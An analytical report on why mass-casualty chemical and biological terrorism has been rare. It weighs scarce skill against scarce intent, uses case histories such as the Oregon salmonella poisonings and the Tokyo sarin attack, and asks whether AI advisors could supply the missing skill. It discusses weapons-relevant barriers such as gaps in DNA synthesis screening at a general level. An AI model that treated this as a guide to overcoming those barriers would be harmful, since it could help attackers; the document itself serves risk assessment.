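# The rarity of attackers with both motive and skill, and whether AI ends it

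## The argument, its terms and the record it explains

Private individuals have been able to obtain explosives, poisons and disease-causing microbes for decades, but they have seldom killed large numbers of people with them. A common explanation is that few people have both the wish to kill many others and the ability to do it. If that is right, society owes part of its safety to the incompetence of the people who most want to harm it. AI systems answer technical questions for anyone who asks, so they could remove this protection by supplying the missing ability. They would do less damage if something else has kept attacks rare.

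In this report, intent means a settled wish to kill many people. Anger, violent fantasy and support for a violent cause do not count. The skill filter is the protection a society gets because most people who want to cause mass death lack the ability. A mass-casualty attack is one in which a person or group other than a state kills or seriously injures at least one hundred people, though the databases cited below also count much smaller events.

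Zanders (1999) writes in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that poisoning stayed limited for most of history because few people had both access to the substances and the knowledge to use them. Organic chemistry and the chemical industry changed this in the 19th century by multiplying toxic compounds and the places to find them. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* that deadly chemicals are now readily available in industry.

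After a Japanese sect released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995 and someone posted anthrax to American politicians and newsrooms in 2001, several senior public figures and political scientists in the United States predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, looked back over roughly 25 years, found that the predictions had not come true and rated the current threat as very low. He also criticized official assessments of biological attack, which had simulated the spread of an agent millions of times under varying wind, temperature and humidity, but assumed a high-quality agent and contained "zero discussion" of who could make or obtain one.

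### The argument as a product

Leitenberg's complaint amounts to saying that the assessments skipped most of the steps between a population and an attack. Writing the steps out as a multiplication makes them hard to skip:

$$A = N \times I \times S \times M \times E \times W$$

Here A is the number of attacks per year, and the other letters stand for the following.

- N is the population, meaning everyone who could in principle carry out an attack that year.
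- I is the share of the population with intent. Nobody can survey it, since people with such a wish have every reason to hide it.
- S is the share of people with intent who have the skill. It can differ from the share of skilled people in the population at large, because trained chemists or microbiologists may be less likely than others to want mass death, or more likely. The name for that difference is the ability-motive correlation.
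- M is the share of those remaining who get the materials, along with the money and workspace to use them.
- E is the share who escape detection until they act. Police, relatives, suppliers and accomplices can all end a plot here.
- W is the share whose attack works. The Tokyo sect's first attempt with nerve gas, in March 1994, failed because the spraying equipment malfunctioned and contaminated its own operators, according to Zanders.

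Each share is a fraction of the people who passed the step before it. Since the terms multiply, a single term close to zero keeps the whole product close to zero. The values also depend on the method of attack. Almost any adult driver has the skill to steer a car into a crowd, so S is near one for that attack, but it is tiny for an attack with a nerve agent. A sound estimate would calculate the product for each method separately and add the results.

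Zanders comes closest to this in the older literature. He describes, but does not quantify, a series of thresholds that the promoters of a new weapon must cross, each of which takes resources. He concludes that terrorists could feasibly acquire chemical or biological weapons but would face enormous obstacles.

The formula treats an attacker as one person, but a group can pool what its members have. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo attack, combined money, scientists and intent in this way. The formula also treats its terms as independent. A skilled person probably finds materials more easily and fails less often, so anything that raises S may also raise M and W. A person without skill may have to ask for help, which lowers E.

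The greater difficulty is that we can observe only A, the product, from history, and many combinations of terms give the same product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a population of one billion, half of the skilled people with intent get materials, half of those escape detection and one in five of those succeeds. Then one in twenty of the skilled people with intent completes an attack.

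| | If intent is common and skill rare | If intent is rare and skill common |
|---|---|---|
| Share with intent | 1 in 1 million (1,000 people) | 1 in 50 million (20 people) |
| Share of those with the skill | 1 in 100 (10 people) | 1 in 2 (10 people) |
| Attacks per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacks per year if all of them gain the skill | 50 | 1 |

Both cases produce one attack every two years, but giving the skill to everyone with intent would multiply attacks by 100 in one case and only double them in the other. Counting past attacks is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so working out what AI changes requires evidence about the terms themselves.

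### The attacks and their tolls

The list of best-known chemical and biological attacks by non-state attackers is short. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, give the toll of the restaurant poisonings in Oregon. Zanders gives the tolls, as they stood in 1999, of Aum Shinrikyo's two deadly releases of the nerve agent sarin. For the 2001 anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to the government anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports 17 infections and 5 deaths. The 17 are most likely the survivors, which would make 22 infections in all. For comparison, the last three rows of the table give rounded official tolls of some of the deadliest attacks by ordinary means.

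| Attack | Means | Deaths | Injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, Oregon, 1984 | Salmonella in restaurant food | 0 | 751 |
| Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Sarin | 7 | 600 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Sarin | 13 | More than 5,500 |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | Anthrax spores sent by post | 5 | 17 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 | Several hundred |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Hijacked airliners | Nearly 3,000 | Thousands |
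| Southern Israel, 7 October 2023 | Guns, rockets and other conventional arms | About 1,200 | Thousands |

The four chemical and biological attacks killed 25 people. Their injury counts are much higher, but such counts can include both people on ventilators and people with stinging eyes, so they are hard to compare with injuries from a bomb. The deadliest attacks did not depend on new weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe September 11 as a combination of two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. They add that guns and several types of bombs account for more than 80 percent of all terrorist attacks in the last decade.

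Famous cases could mislead, so the overall counts matter more. Tin and colleagues used a database from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, and found 565 events between 1990 and 2020 in which non-state attackers used, or planned or threatened to use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some events involved more than one kind of agent and are counted under each. The 434 chemical events killed 965 people, about 2.2 per event. The 123 biological events killed 19, about 0.15 per event. The 57 radiological and 18 nuclear events killed nobody.

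Counts that exclude plots and threats are much lower. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) reports 33 biological attacks from 1970 to 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which START also built. These attacks killed 9 people and injured 806, and they make up 0.02 percent of all terrorist attacks in the database. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone still warn that biological weapons can injure people on a scale that conventional weapons do not match. Their warning depends heavily on the Oregon case, which accounts for 751 of the 806 injuries.

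Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found 353 chemical attacks in the same database. The yearly number rose to 32 in 2016, then fell to between three and five by 2020 and 2021. Half of the attacks took place in South Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel* reports that chemical, biological and radiological weapons together accounted for 0.2 percent of terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019.

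The gap between 123 biological events and 33 biological attacks comes largely from the rules for counting. The larger set includes plots and threats, excludes purely criminal cases, and classifies each event by the agent the plotters meant to use, even if they never had it. Ricin, a plant poison, accounts for 51 of the 123. Both sets rely on public reports, and the larger one probably overstates the share of countries with more press coverage (the United States has 118 of its 565 events). Wartime reports add more uncertainty. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel* lists 1,500 people injured by rockets carrying mustard gas in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2016. But Leitenberg describes reported casualties from the Islamic State's chemical weapons as very low, and suspects that both the group and the Syrian government had reasons to inflate reports of use.

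The number of attempts is therefore uncertain. The low number of deaths is more reliable, because a chemical or biological attack that killed hundreds of people in peacetime would be hard to overlook. Attacks that cause illness but no deaths can be mistaken for accidents for a long time, as happened in the Oregon case.

### Oregon, 1984

In 1981 followers of the Indian spiritual leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh began building a commune on a ranch in rural Oregon. It had some 2,500 permanent residents, its own police force and a bitter quarrel with its neighbours over land. By 1984 its leaders wanted to win control of the county in the autumn election, but local voters far outnumbered the commune's members, so the leaders bused in more than 3,500 homeless people from around the country to register as voters. Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, also took up the idea of making opposing voters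 too ill to vote.

Ma Anand Puja, a licensed nurse who ran the commune's medical corporation, was responsible for the work. Turner and colleagues stress that the operation was small, that its resources were limited and legally obtained, and that most of Puja's employees never knew of it. Early trials made two visiting county officials ill but did not cause illness on the scale the leaders wanted. In September 1984 small teams contaminated food at ten restaurants in The Dalles, a town of about 10,500 people, and 751 people developed severe food poisoning. Nobody died, though a pregnant woman and her newborn barely survived.

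Health investigators concluded that November that restaurant staff had mishandled food. When the Oregon congressman James Weaver told Congress in February 1985 that the commune was to blame, critics called him paranoid. He was proved right only when the commune collapsed under several criminal investigations, members confessed and investigators found the laboratory. Sheela pleaded guilty in April 1986 and served three years in prison. The group had already given up mass poisoning, in October 1984 by Zanders's account, once it realised that the plot would not change the election.

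By the formula, this group passed every step except intent. It had enough skill for a germ that rarely kills, it got the materials, it escaped detection until well after the attack, and the attack worked. But its leaders wanted to keep voters sick at home. Rajneesh reportedly said that it was best not to hurt people, and that his followers should not worry if a few died, which is callous but falls short of a settled wish to kill many. Whether the poisonings count as a mass-casualty attack depends on how many of the 751 were seriously ill. The case shows that a nurse and a few helpers could sicken hundreds of people, but not whether they could have made something deadly if they had wanted to.

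### Four explanations of the same record

Experts explain this history differently. Turner and colleagues argue that large biological attacks are very hard to carry out, even for organised groups with money. CSIS researchers agree, but add that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in killing on that scale with disease. Either explanation would lead us to expect few attacks and few casualties.

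Four explanations could account for why mass-casualty attacks have been rare, and more than one may be true. The first is that skill was scarce among people who wanted to cause mass death, and few skilled people shared that aim. The second is that intent was so scarce that attacks would have been rare even if the skill had been common. The third is that making a weapon work takes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and working beside others and which written instructions do not fully convey. The fourth is that plotters had to approach accomplices, teachers or suppliers for what they lacked, and exposed themselves by doing so.

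## The view that skill was scarce and AI supplies it

The worry that private individuals would gain the skill for mass killing predates chatbots. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set it out in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in Wired magazine. He argued that 20th-century nuclear weapons had required guarded information and nearly unobtainable materials, and that chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither big facilities nor rare materials, so that knowledge alone would be enough to do harm with them. He thought the result would be a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals."

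Joy's example was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy recalled a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, takes revenge with a plague, and he remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. Kaczynski was intelligent and determined to kill, but he had not trained in biology.

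Some of Joy's forecasts have not come true. He thought that "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, were quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. His main fear about intelligent machines was that they would displace people. Later writers added the idea that a machine might teach biology to a killer.

### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned Joy's remark about luck into an argument about large numbers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but in a large population a few would, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls the people who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Once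 enough people have the means to do so, some of them will belong to this group.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that n people are able to carry out an attack and that each has an independent chance p of being willing. The chance that at least one of them is willing is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each able person has a one in a million chance of being willing to attack. The chance of finding at least one willing person is then about 1 percent among 10,000 able people, about 63 percent among a million, and nearly 100 percent among ten million. But if each person's chance were one in a hundred billion, the chance of finding one would stay below 10 percent even if everyone on Earth were able.

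Bostrom describes p only as small but appreciable, and his argument holds only if p is large enough. His best evidence is that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. He also expects a first attack to make the idea familiar everywhere, which would raise p for everyone else.

Bostrom adds that the more destructive a single attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still endanger civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. The case for worrying about scarce skill is therefore much stronger for pandemics than for nerve gas, because a few willing people would be enough. He leaves open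 whether any technology this dangerous could be discovered, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none could.

### Two populations and an adviser

Bostrom reasons that as the number of able people grows, it becomes more likely to include a willing one. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting with willing people who lack ability. He writes that only a small percentage of the population has the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that the overlap with those who would want to is "even smaller". An AI model that could advise as well as a human expert would give expert advice to anyone who could use it.

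The overlap between two groups can never be larger than either group, and it could be tiny by chance alone, so an "even smaller" overlap is not evidence that experts are unusually peaceful. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the skill, one in a million has the intent, and the two are unrelated. A world of eight billion people would then contain 800,000 people with the skill and 8,000 with the intent, but on average fewer than one with both. If AI gave the skill to everyone with the intent, the number with both would rise from about one to 8,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the two groups could coexist for decades with almost no overlap, and how much could change if AI taught the skill to people with the intent.

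In an earlier primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky describes the person he has in mind as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. He proposes setting the danger level at a model that gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. He judged that the best models at the time probably fell short of it. He also thought researchers still had to test the central premise, that an expert advising from a distance could get a novice through the work.

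### Amodei's argument

The fullest recent version of this view is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay begins with Joy's idea that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't release a plague.

He then argues that skill and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. He thinks exceptions such as Kaczynski, the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo became famous because they were so unusual. Even they did not attack with a contagious disease, which he attributes to a lack of ability.

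Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Amodei answers that if an attack demands high ability, those who succeed will have high ability, whatever the correlation in the wider population. This shows that educated terrorists are compatible with a negative correlation, but not that the correlation exists, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

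Amodei worries more about a model guiding an average person through a long process than about one reciting facts. The model would help the person find and fix what went wrong at each step. He compares this to technical support for someone who is bad with computers, but lasting weeks or months. With this help, a loner would gain the ability of a trained virologist without the career and temperament that usually come with it. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested to him that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

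The last step in Amodei's argument is Bostrom's. Amodei thinks that if millions of people could attempt a major attack over a few years, there is a serious risk that one would succeed, with casualties potentially in the millions. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible.

This argument depends less on the negative correlation between skill and intent than it seems to. If AI made everyone able, the number of people with both motive and ability would be the number with motive, whatever the correlation had been before. The correlation does matter for interpreting the past, because the stronger it was, the more would-be killers there could have been without our seeing attacks. Amodei says he worries there are "potentially a large number" of malicious people of average ability, but he does not estimate how many.

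### How many people are already able

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, says in Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch. He does not claim that any of them would misuse this skill. They also could not start a pandemic at will because, he says, nobody yet knows of a virus that would cause a new one if released.

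Esvelt (2021) had separated these two requirements in testimony to the US House of Representatives. An attacker would have to know of a virus capable of causing a pandemic and obtain an infectious sample. By that test, he estimated that no actor was known to have access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands were likely to gain it in the near future.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt predicts that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled individuals will have access to the information they need to cause a pandemic single-handedly. He also says that identifying a virus as pandemic-capable would let more than 1,000 people assemble it. The two figures are consistent, because "more than 1,000" is a minimum and the forecast is about a later date. But nobody can test thousands of people at the bench, so any estimate has to start from the number with some relevant training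 and guess what share could do the work unaided. The figure of 30,000 is therefore best read as a rough order of magnitude.

Esvelt's estimate also supports a different argument from Amodei's. His 30,000 people already have the skill but don't know which virus to make, so he wants governments to stop research that aims to identify pandemic viruses, through what he calls a pandemic test-ban treaty. On his account, a scientific publication could make thousands of people dangerous overnight, with no help from AI.

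Writers on AI apply the same reasoning to skill. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that only a few experts used to have virology knowledge, and that leading models now outperform human scientists at troubleshooting virology procedures, which lowers the barrier to biological weapons. Karnofsky describes analysts who start from past catastrophes and ask how the risk would change if more actors could cause them.

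### Does the risk grow with the number of able people?

The simplest answer is that twice as many able people means twice the risk. This holds only if the newly able resemble the people who were able before. Suppose that n₀ people have the skill today and AI adds n₁ more. Let i₀ and i₁ be the shares of each group with intent, and let b₀ and b₁ be the shares of those who get past all the remaining obstacles, from finding materials to making the attack work. The expected number of attacks, relative to today, is then

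$$R = 1 + \frac{n_1}{n_0} \times \frac{i_1}{i_0} \times \frac{b_1}{b_0}$$

This example starts with Esvelt's 30,000 people and adds another 30 million, a thousand times as many, who gain the skill through AI. The 30 million figure is invented, as are the other values below.

| Intent among the newly able, relative to today's experts | Chance of passing the other obstacles, relative to today's experts | Attacks relative to today |
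|---|---|---|
| Ten times as common | The same | About 10,000 times |
| Equally common | The same | About 1,000 times |
| Equally common | One hundredth | 11 times |
| One tenth as common | One hundredth | 2 times |

So we can infer that more people with the skill means more risk if those who gain it through AI are at least as likely as existing experts to intend harm, and if the other barriers to an attack don't change. If Amodei is right that skill and motive are negatively correlated, the first condition holds, because the people who gain the skill would be more inclined to kill than the experts are.

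The second condition is more doubtful. A working virologist has a laboratory, colleagues and an ordinary reason to order supplies. A loner with excellent advice has none of these, and may also lack the manual skill that advice can't provide. Karnofsky partly agrees. He says tight enough restrictions on key materials and on DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, could make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert help. Esvelt claims secure and universal screening of DNA synthesis could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If so, screening alone could offset a hundredfold increase in the number of people with the necessary skill.

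But that protection is mostly a proposal. Amodei notes that the United States had no federal requirement for suppliers to screen orders when he wrote, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order they had good reason to refuse. He also thinks advances in biology have already made materials easier to get. The remaining barriers could therefore weaken while skill spreads, and simply counting the people with the skill would then understate the change.

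### Patience and taste

Amodei himself raises what he calls the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen anyone else make. A model could in principle be useful for an attack, but violent people may not want to use it that way. Most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and disease may not appeal to them because it could well infect them, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies many violent people have, and is hard to aim at chosen victims. The work would also take months, even with an AI explaining every step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

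He adds that styles of murder come and go like fads. Serial killing was very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, without any new technology to explain the change.

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* makes the related argument that attackers who do plan carefully choose the tool most likely to achieve their goal. For almost any goal, that is a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, all of which are cheaper and easier to control than a disease. Together, the two objections cover impulsive and calculating attackers, but not people who want as many deaths as possible and don't mind who dies.

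Amodei replies that the attackers' lack of interest is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and people have already used language models in attacks, though not biological ones. Ideological terrorists are willing to work for a long time, as the September 11 hijackers did. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has an obvious reason to consider disease, and advances in biology might add another motive by making it possible to target people of a particular ancestry. He argues that the motive only has to arise once, even if it is extremely rare.

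This argument addresses attackers' taste in methods better than their patience. If their preferred methods change without a visible cause, nobody should count on their present lack of interest in disease lasting. The hijackers are a weaker example, because they belonged to an organisation with money and recruits that could have looked for biologists without AI. The point that one attack is enough shows that the risk is above zero, but not how large it is in any given decade.

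Kaczynski would have been a better example for Amodei. He worked alone, kept going for 17 years and had advanced training in a difficult subject. Amodei believes that models without safeguards are probably close to being able to help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process. The first people to benefit may therefore be capable, persistent people trained in other fields, rather than the disturbed loner at the centre of his essay. Such people are presumably much rarer than angry loners, though Esvelt argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that individuals and groups who want to destroy all human life are more common than one might think.

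## The view that intent was scarce

Attacks on crowds with easily available weapons are rare, which is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's remark that people who want to destroy all human life are more common than one might think. Almost any adult can get a knife or a car, many can buy a gun, and crowds gather every day. If a settled wish to kill many people were common, such attacks would be common too. The wish must therefore be rare, and a shortage of chemists and microbiologists among would-be killers cannot have prevented many massacres.

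This argument also gives a way to estimate intent. For the simplest methods, the formula's shares for skill (S) and materials (M) are both close to one, so the number of simple attacks depends mainly on how many people have the intent, how many of them the police stop and how often the attack works.

### Simple means, seldom used

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the bluntest version of this view in *Terrorism Is Not Effective*. He cites a database of more than 19,000 terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2004, only 35 percent of which injured anyone. Yet people acting alone, with no backing and sometimes only a few hours of preparation, have killed dozens. He reasons that either terrorists are stupid or killing is not what matters most to them. He settles on the second explanation because stupidity might explain the habits of one group, but hardly those of nearly every group over centuries.

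His own explanation is that members of violent groups like elaborate plots because they are fun to talk about with each other, and few would accept years of dull, solitary discipline even if it killed more people. He adds that ordinary people could also do terrible damage if they gave up everything for it, but almost nobody wants anything that much. If he is right, many members of terrorist groups have no settled wish to kill many people, even though they belong to organisations that kill.

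Gwern compares lone killers from a list of the deadliest on record with typical terrorist attacks, which makes the comparison lopsided. He also treats the scale of September 11 as an accident. But the argument requires only that one person with ordinary means can kill dozens, and his examples show that.

In *The Missing Martyrs*, Kurzman (2011), a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, asks why attacks by Muslim extremists are so rare when hostility to the West is widespread in parts of the Muslim world and violence is easy. The book begins with an attack on his own campus in 2006, when a recent graduate drove a rented car towards a plaza full of students, planning to kill as many as possible, but nobody died. From opinion surveys, interviews and the extremists' own documents, he argues that the extremists have been both ineffective and unpopular. Publishers Weekly's review mentions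 his history of liberal Islam and the backlash that radicals have provoked among other Muslims. Deseret News' *Why are there so few Muslim terrorists* counts 123 Americans whom Muslim extremists murdered in the United States after September 11, out of more than 240,000 homicides, or about one in 2,000.

The security writer Bruce Schneier's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* appeared in May 2010, days after a car bomb failed in Times Square in New York. It gives three reasons why attacks are rare, and his *9/11 Made us Safer?* later ranked them. The main reason is that there are very few terrorists. The second is that attacks are harder to carry out than films suggest, and the third is that small attacks no longer help the groups behind them much.

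Schneier only partly supports the view that intent was scarce. He writes that most of the plotters caught in the United States were amateurs who mostly lacked the skill to carry out the attacks they planned. But he thought that a loner willing to die could succeed after a few days of planning. An organisation had a harder time, because it had to bring together people, a plot and materials without anyone making a mistake.

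John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, concluded in his book *Overblown* that the United States has wildly overreacted to terrorism, according to Good Authority's *The hypothesis that dare not speak its name*. In *The Terrorism Delusion*, Mueller and Stewart quote Rudy Giuliani, who was mayor of New York on September 11, 2001, recalling that any security expert would have told you that day to expect dozens more attacks. Mueller complains in *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* that when the attacks did not come, the people who had predicted them often credited hasty and expensive security measures.

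Those measures did stop some people. RAND's *U.S. More Able Than Ever to Combat Terrorism* (2016) reports that the authorities had uncovered and interrupted close to 90 percent of jihadist plots in the United States since September 11. It names six attacks that got through in those 15 years. If no others got through, and those six made up a tenth of all plots, there were about 60 plots, or four a year. In a country of some 320 million people, that is one plot a year for every 80 million.

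The estimate is crude. It leaves out killers with other motives, RAND's list of six may be incomplete, and some of the interrupted plots might have failed anyway. Tight security may also have deterred people from plotting. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, police work would not be hiding a large number of would-be mass killers.

### Why groups hold back

Brian Michael Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the classic explanation for terrorists' restraint. According to the Los Angeles Times (2008), he said at a 1975 meeting at Los Alamos that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." He was thinking about nuclear weapons. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) argued that mass casualties would not serve terrorists' goals and could alienate the population. A nuclear explosion therefore seemed to him among the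 least likely threats, and hoaxes and minor incidents more plausible.

The attacks of the period fit this view well. Some bombers in the 1970s telephoned ahead to warn people. Brookings' *Notes on the Future of Terrorism* states that attacks killing ten or more people were unusual, and those killing 100 or more were exceptionally rare.

Jenkins revised his view as attacks grew deadlier. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he still thought killing large numbers with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would not serve most groups, but that he predicted rising casualties. In RAND's *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), he wrote that many terrorists "want a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead." He added that terrorism had become so common that attacks had to kill more people to make headlines, and that ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political agendas.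 He thought jihadists seemed ready to murder millions if necessary, but noted that even the most fanatical still argued about whether they could accept Muslim casualties and whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good.

The need for an audience can also push terrorist groups towards attacks that are hard to carry out. According to Kevin Drum in Mother Jones' *Suicide Is the Gating Item That Prevents Most Cases of Small-Scale Terror*, experts told the columnist Megan McArdle that these groups perform for possible recruits and donors as well as for their victims. Recruits and donors like grand attacks on famous targets, which tend to be well protected, so groups do less damage than they could.

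Drum adds that most mass shootings and car bombings need someone willing to die, or spend life in prison, for the cause. Such people are scarce even among extreme jihadists, and a group that has a few will not use them for a small attack. By this account, a person can sincerely want mass death and still do nothing, because they are unwilling to die or spend life in prison for it.

### The forecasts of a mass-destruction attack

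In the late 1990s many American experts thought that terrorists' old restraint was ending. In 1998 Ashton Carter, John Deutch and Philip Zelikow warned in *Foreign Affairs* of a new threat of catastrophic terrorism. RAND's *This Time It Is Different* (2001) recalls two official warnings. The National Commission on Terrorism said in June 2000 that terrorists sought mass casualties, including on American soil. Another commission thought attacks on Americans at home were likely within 25 years, possibly with heavy casualties. September 11 proved both commissions right about the casualties, though the attackers used airliners.

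The forecasts that named a weapon were less accurate. Leitenberg names the political scientist Graham Allison, Senator Richard Lugar and the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman among those who encouraged the mistaken expectation of a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years. He has little respect for the surveys of expert opinion that some of the forecasts relied on. He also says that analysts writing just after 2001 worked amid apprehension that reinforced itself.

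Leitenberg's survey of terrorist groups is more useful here than a failed forecast, which could mean that the forecasters overrated either the terrorists' intent or their skill. In 2018 he could name only two groups that ought to cause concern, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and he suspected that both were already too weak. He expected Hezbollah and Hamas, both well organised and militarily strong, to leave biological weapons alone. Around 2008 two American officials had told him privately that several terrorist groups were interested in such weapons, but they offered no evidence, and ten years later no such groups had come to light.

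Few organisations, then, were interested in biological weapons. Al-Qaeda did want one, but it failed because it lacked the skill. It paid a microbiologist with a doctorate to buy equipment and find a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he did not succeed. It gave the work to a man with a bachelor's degree who had tested blood and urine samples in the Malaysian army. According to Leitenberg, he achieved nothing, and the group never had a strain that could cause disease.

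### What analysts expect of AI

Several analysts have applied these arguments to AI. CSIS researchers argue that a bomb that fails to go off wastes money and embarrasses the group, and a botched operation can expose its whole network. Experimenting is also risky because it gives the police more to notice. Groups therefore stay with guns, ordinary bombs and vehicles, which are cheap and dependable. Even the Islamic State would not want to spread a disease that could kill its own supporters. The researchers expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to produce many highly sophisticated attacks.

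Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, studied how the Islamic State adopts new technology. Supporters usually experiment first, and the leadership then approves what has worked. In June 2025, a magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared using AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted this as a mistake. It suggested using chatbots for things like finding ideas for a halal business, and did not discuss planning attacks. Some supporters in online forums did ask chatbots about explosives, but Broekaert and Clarke could not tell whether this led to anything. They conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe and the likely ones only moderately more severe, but warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

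These forecasts depend on the assumption that future attackers will resemble past ones. Groups avoid complicated weapons partly because such weapons often fail. If AI made them dependable, groups would lose that reason to avoid them. They would still care about their supporters, but that concern is much more likely to deter them from starting a pandemic than from using a nerve agent in a foreign city.

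### What unused means leave open

The explanations for restraint partly undercut the argument from unused means. If al-Qaeda passed over small attacks because they would not impress its donors, their absence is weak evidence of how much it wanted large ones. A person who wants to kill millions and sees no point in killing ten would also be missing from a count of simple attacks, and might act only when a much larger attack became possible. It seems unlikely that many individuals feel this way, since most known mass killers have used whatever weapon was to hand. The objection is stronger for ambitious organisations.

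Unused means may also reflect poor imagination or planning. Anyone with a car could have driven it into a crowd long before such attacks became frequent, so an obvious method can apparently go unnoticed for decades. An AI that suggests methods and corrects plans might therefore matter even when attackers already have the technical skill they need. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies compares the Boston Marathon bombing (5 dead by his count) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris (130). He attributes the gaps largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

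The Paris comparison is weak evidence for this. The San Bernardino attackers were a married couple, whereas the Paris attackers were a larger team backed by an organisation, and some had fought in Syria. Advice from a chatbot would not have turned the couple into that team. But Brobst identifies a gap in the case for scarce intent, which is that AI could help people who would have attacked anyway to kill more, even if it leads nobody else to attack.

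Ideas were not always missing, either. As Gwern notes, jihadist groups have told followers for years in online propaganda that one determined person can attack with simple weapons, and that operatives who try ambitious plots without the skills do less damage. Few followers acted on it. At least for that audience, willingness seems to have been scarcer than ideas.

A magazine can make general suggestions but, unlike an adviser, can't answer questions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that AI offers a plotter the flexibility of a human guide without involving another person. They think this will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, but they don't estimate by how much. They also expect physical obstacles to limit how severe the attacks become.

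The argument that intent is scarce is weakest where a single attack could be catastrophic. At one plot a year for every 80 million people, a world of eight billion would produce about 100 plots a year, nearly all involving guns, vehicles or bombs. Suppose, for illustration, that one plotter in 1,000 wanted to release a contagious disease and did not care whom it killed. One such person would appear about every ten years. That person would barely change the yearly number of murders with a gun, but could kill millions with a working pandemic virus. Avoiding those deaths would depend entirely on the person lacking the skill or the materials, or on someone noticing in time.

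Among possible attackers, CSIS researchers worry most about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death or the end of the world rather than political change. The FBI now classifies some of them as "nihilistic violent extremists", people who hate society at large and hope to cause its collapse. They have no donors to impress or supporters to protect, so they lack many of the restraints that organisations face.

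## The view that skill is more than information

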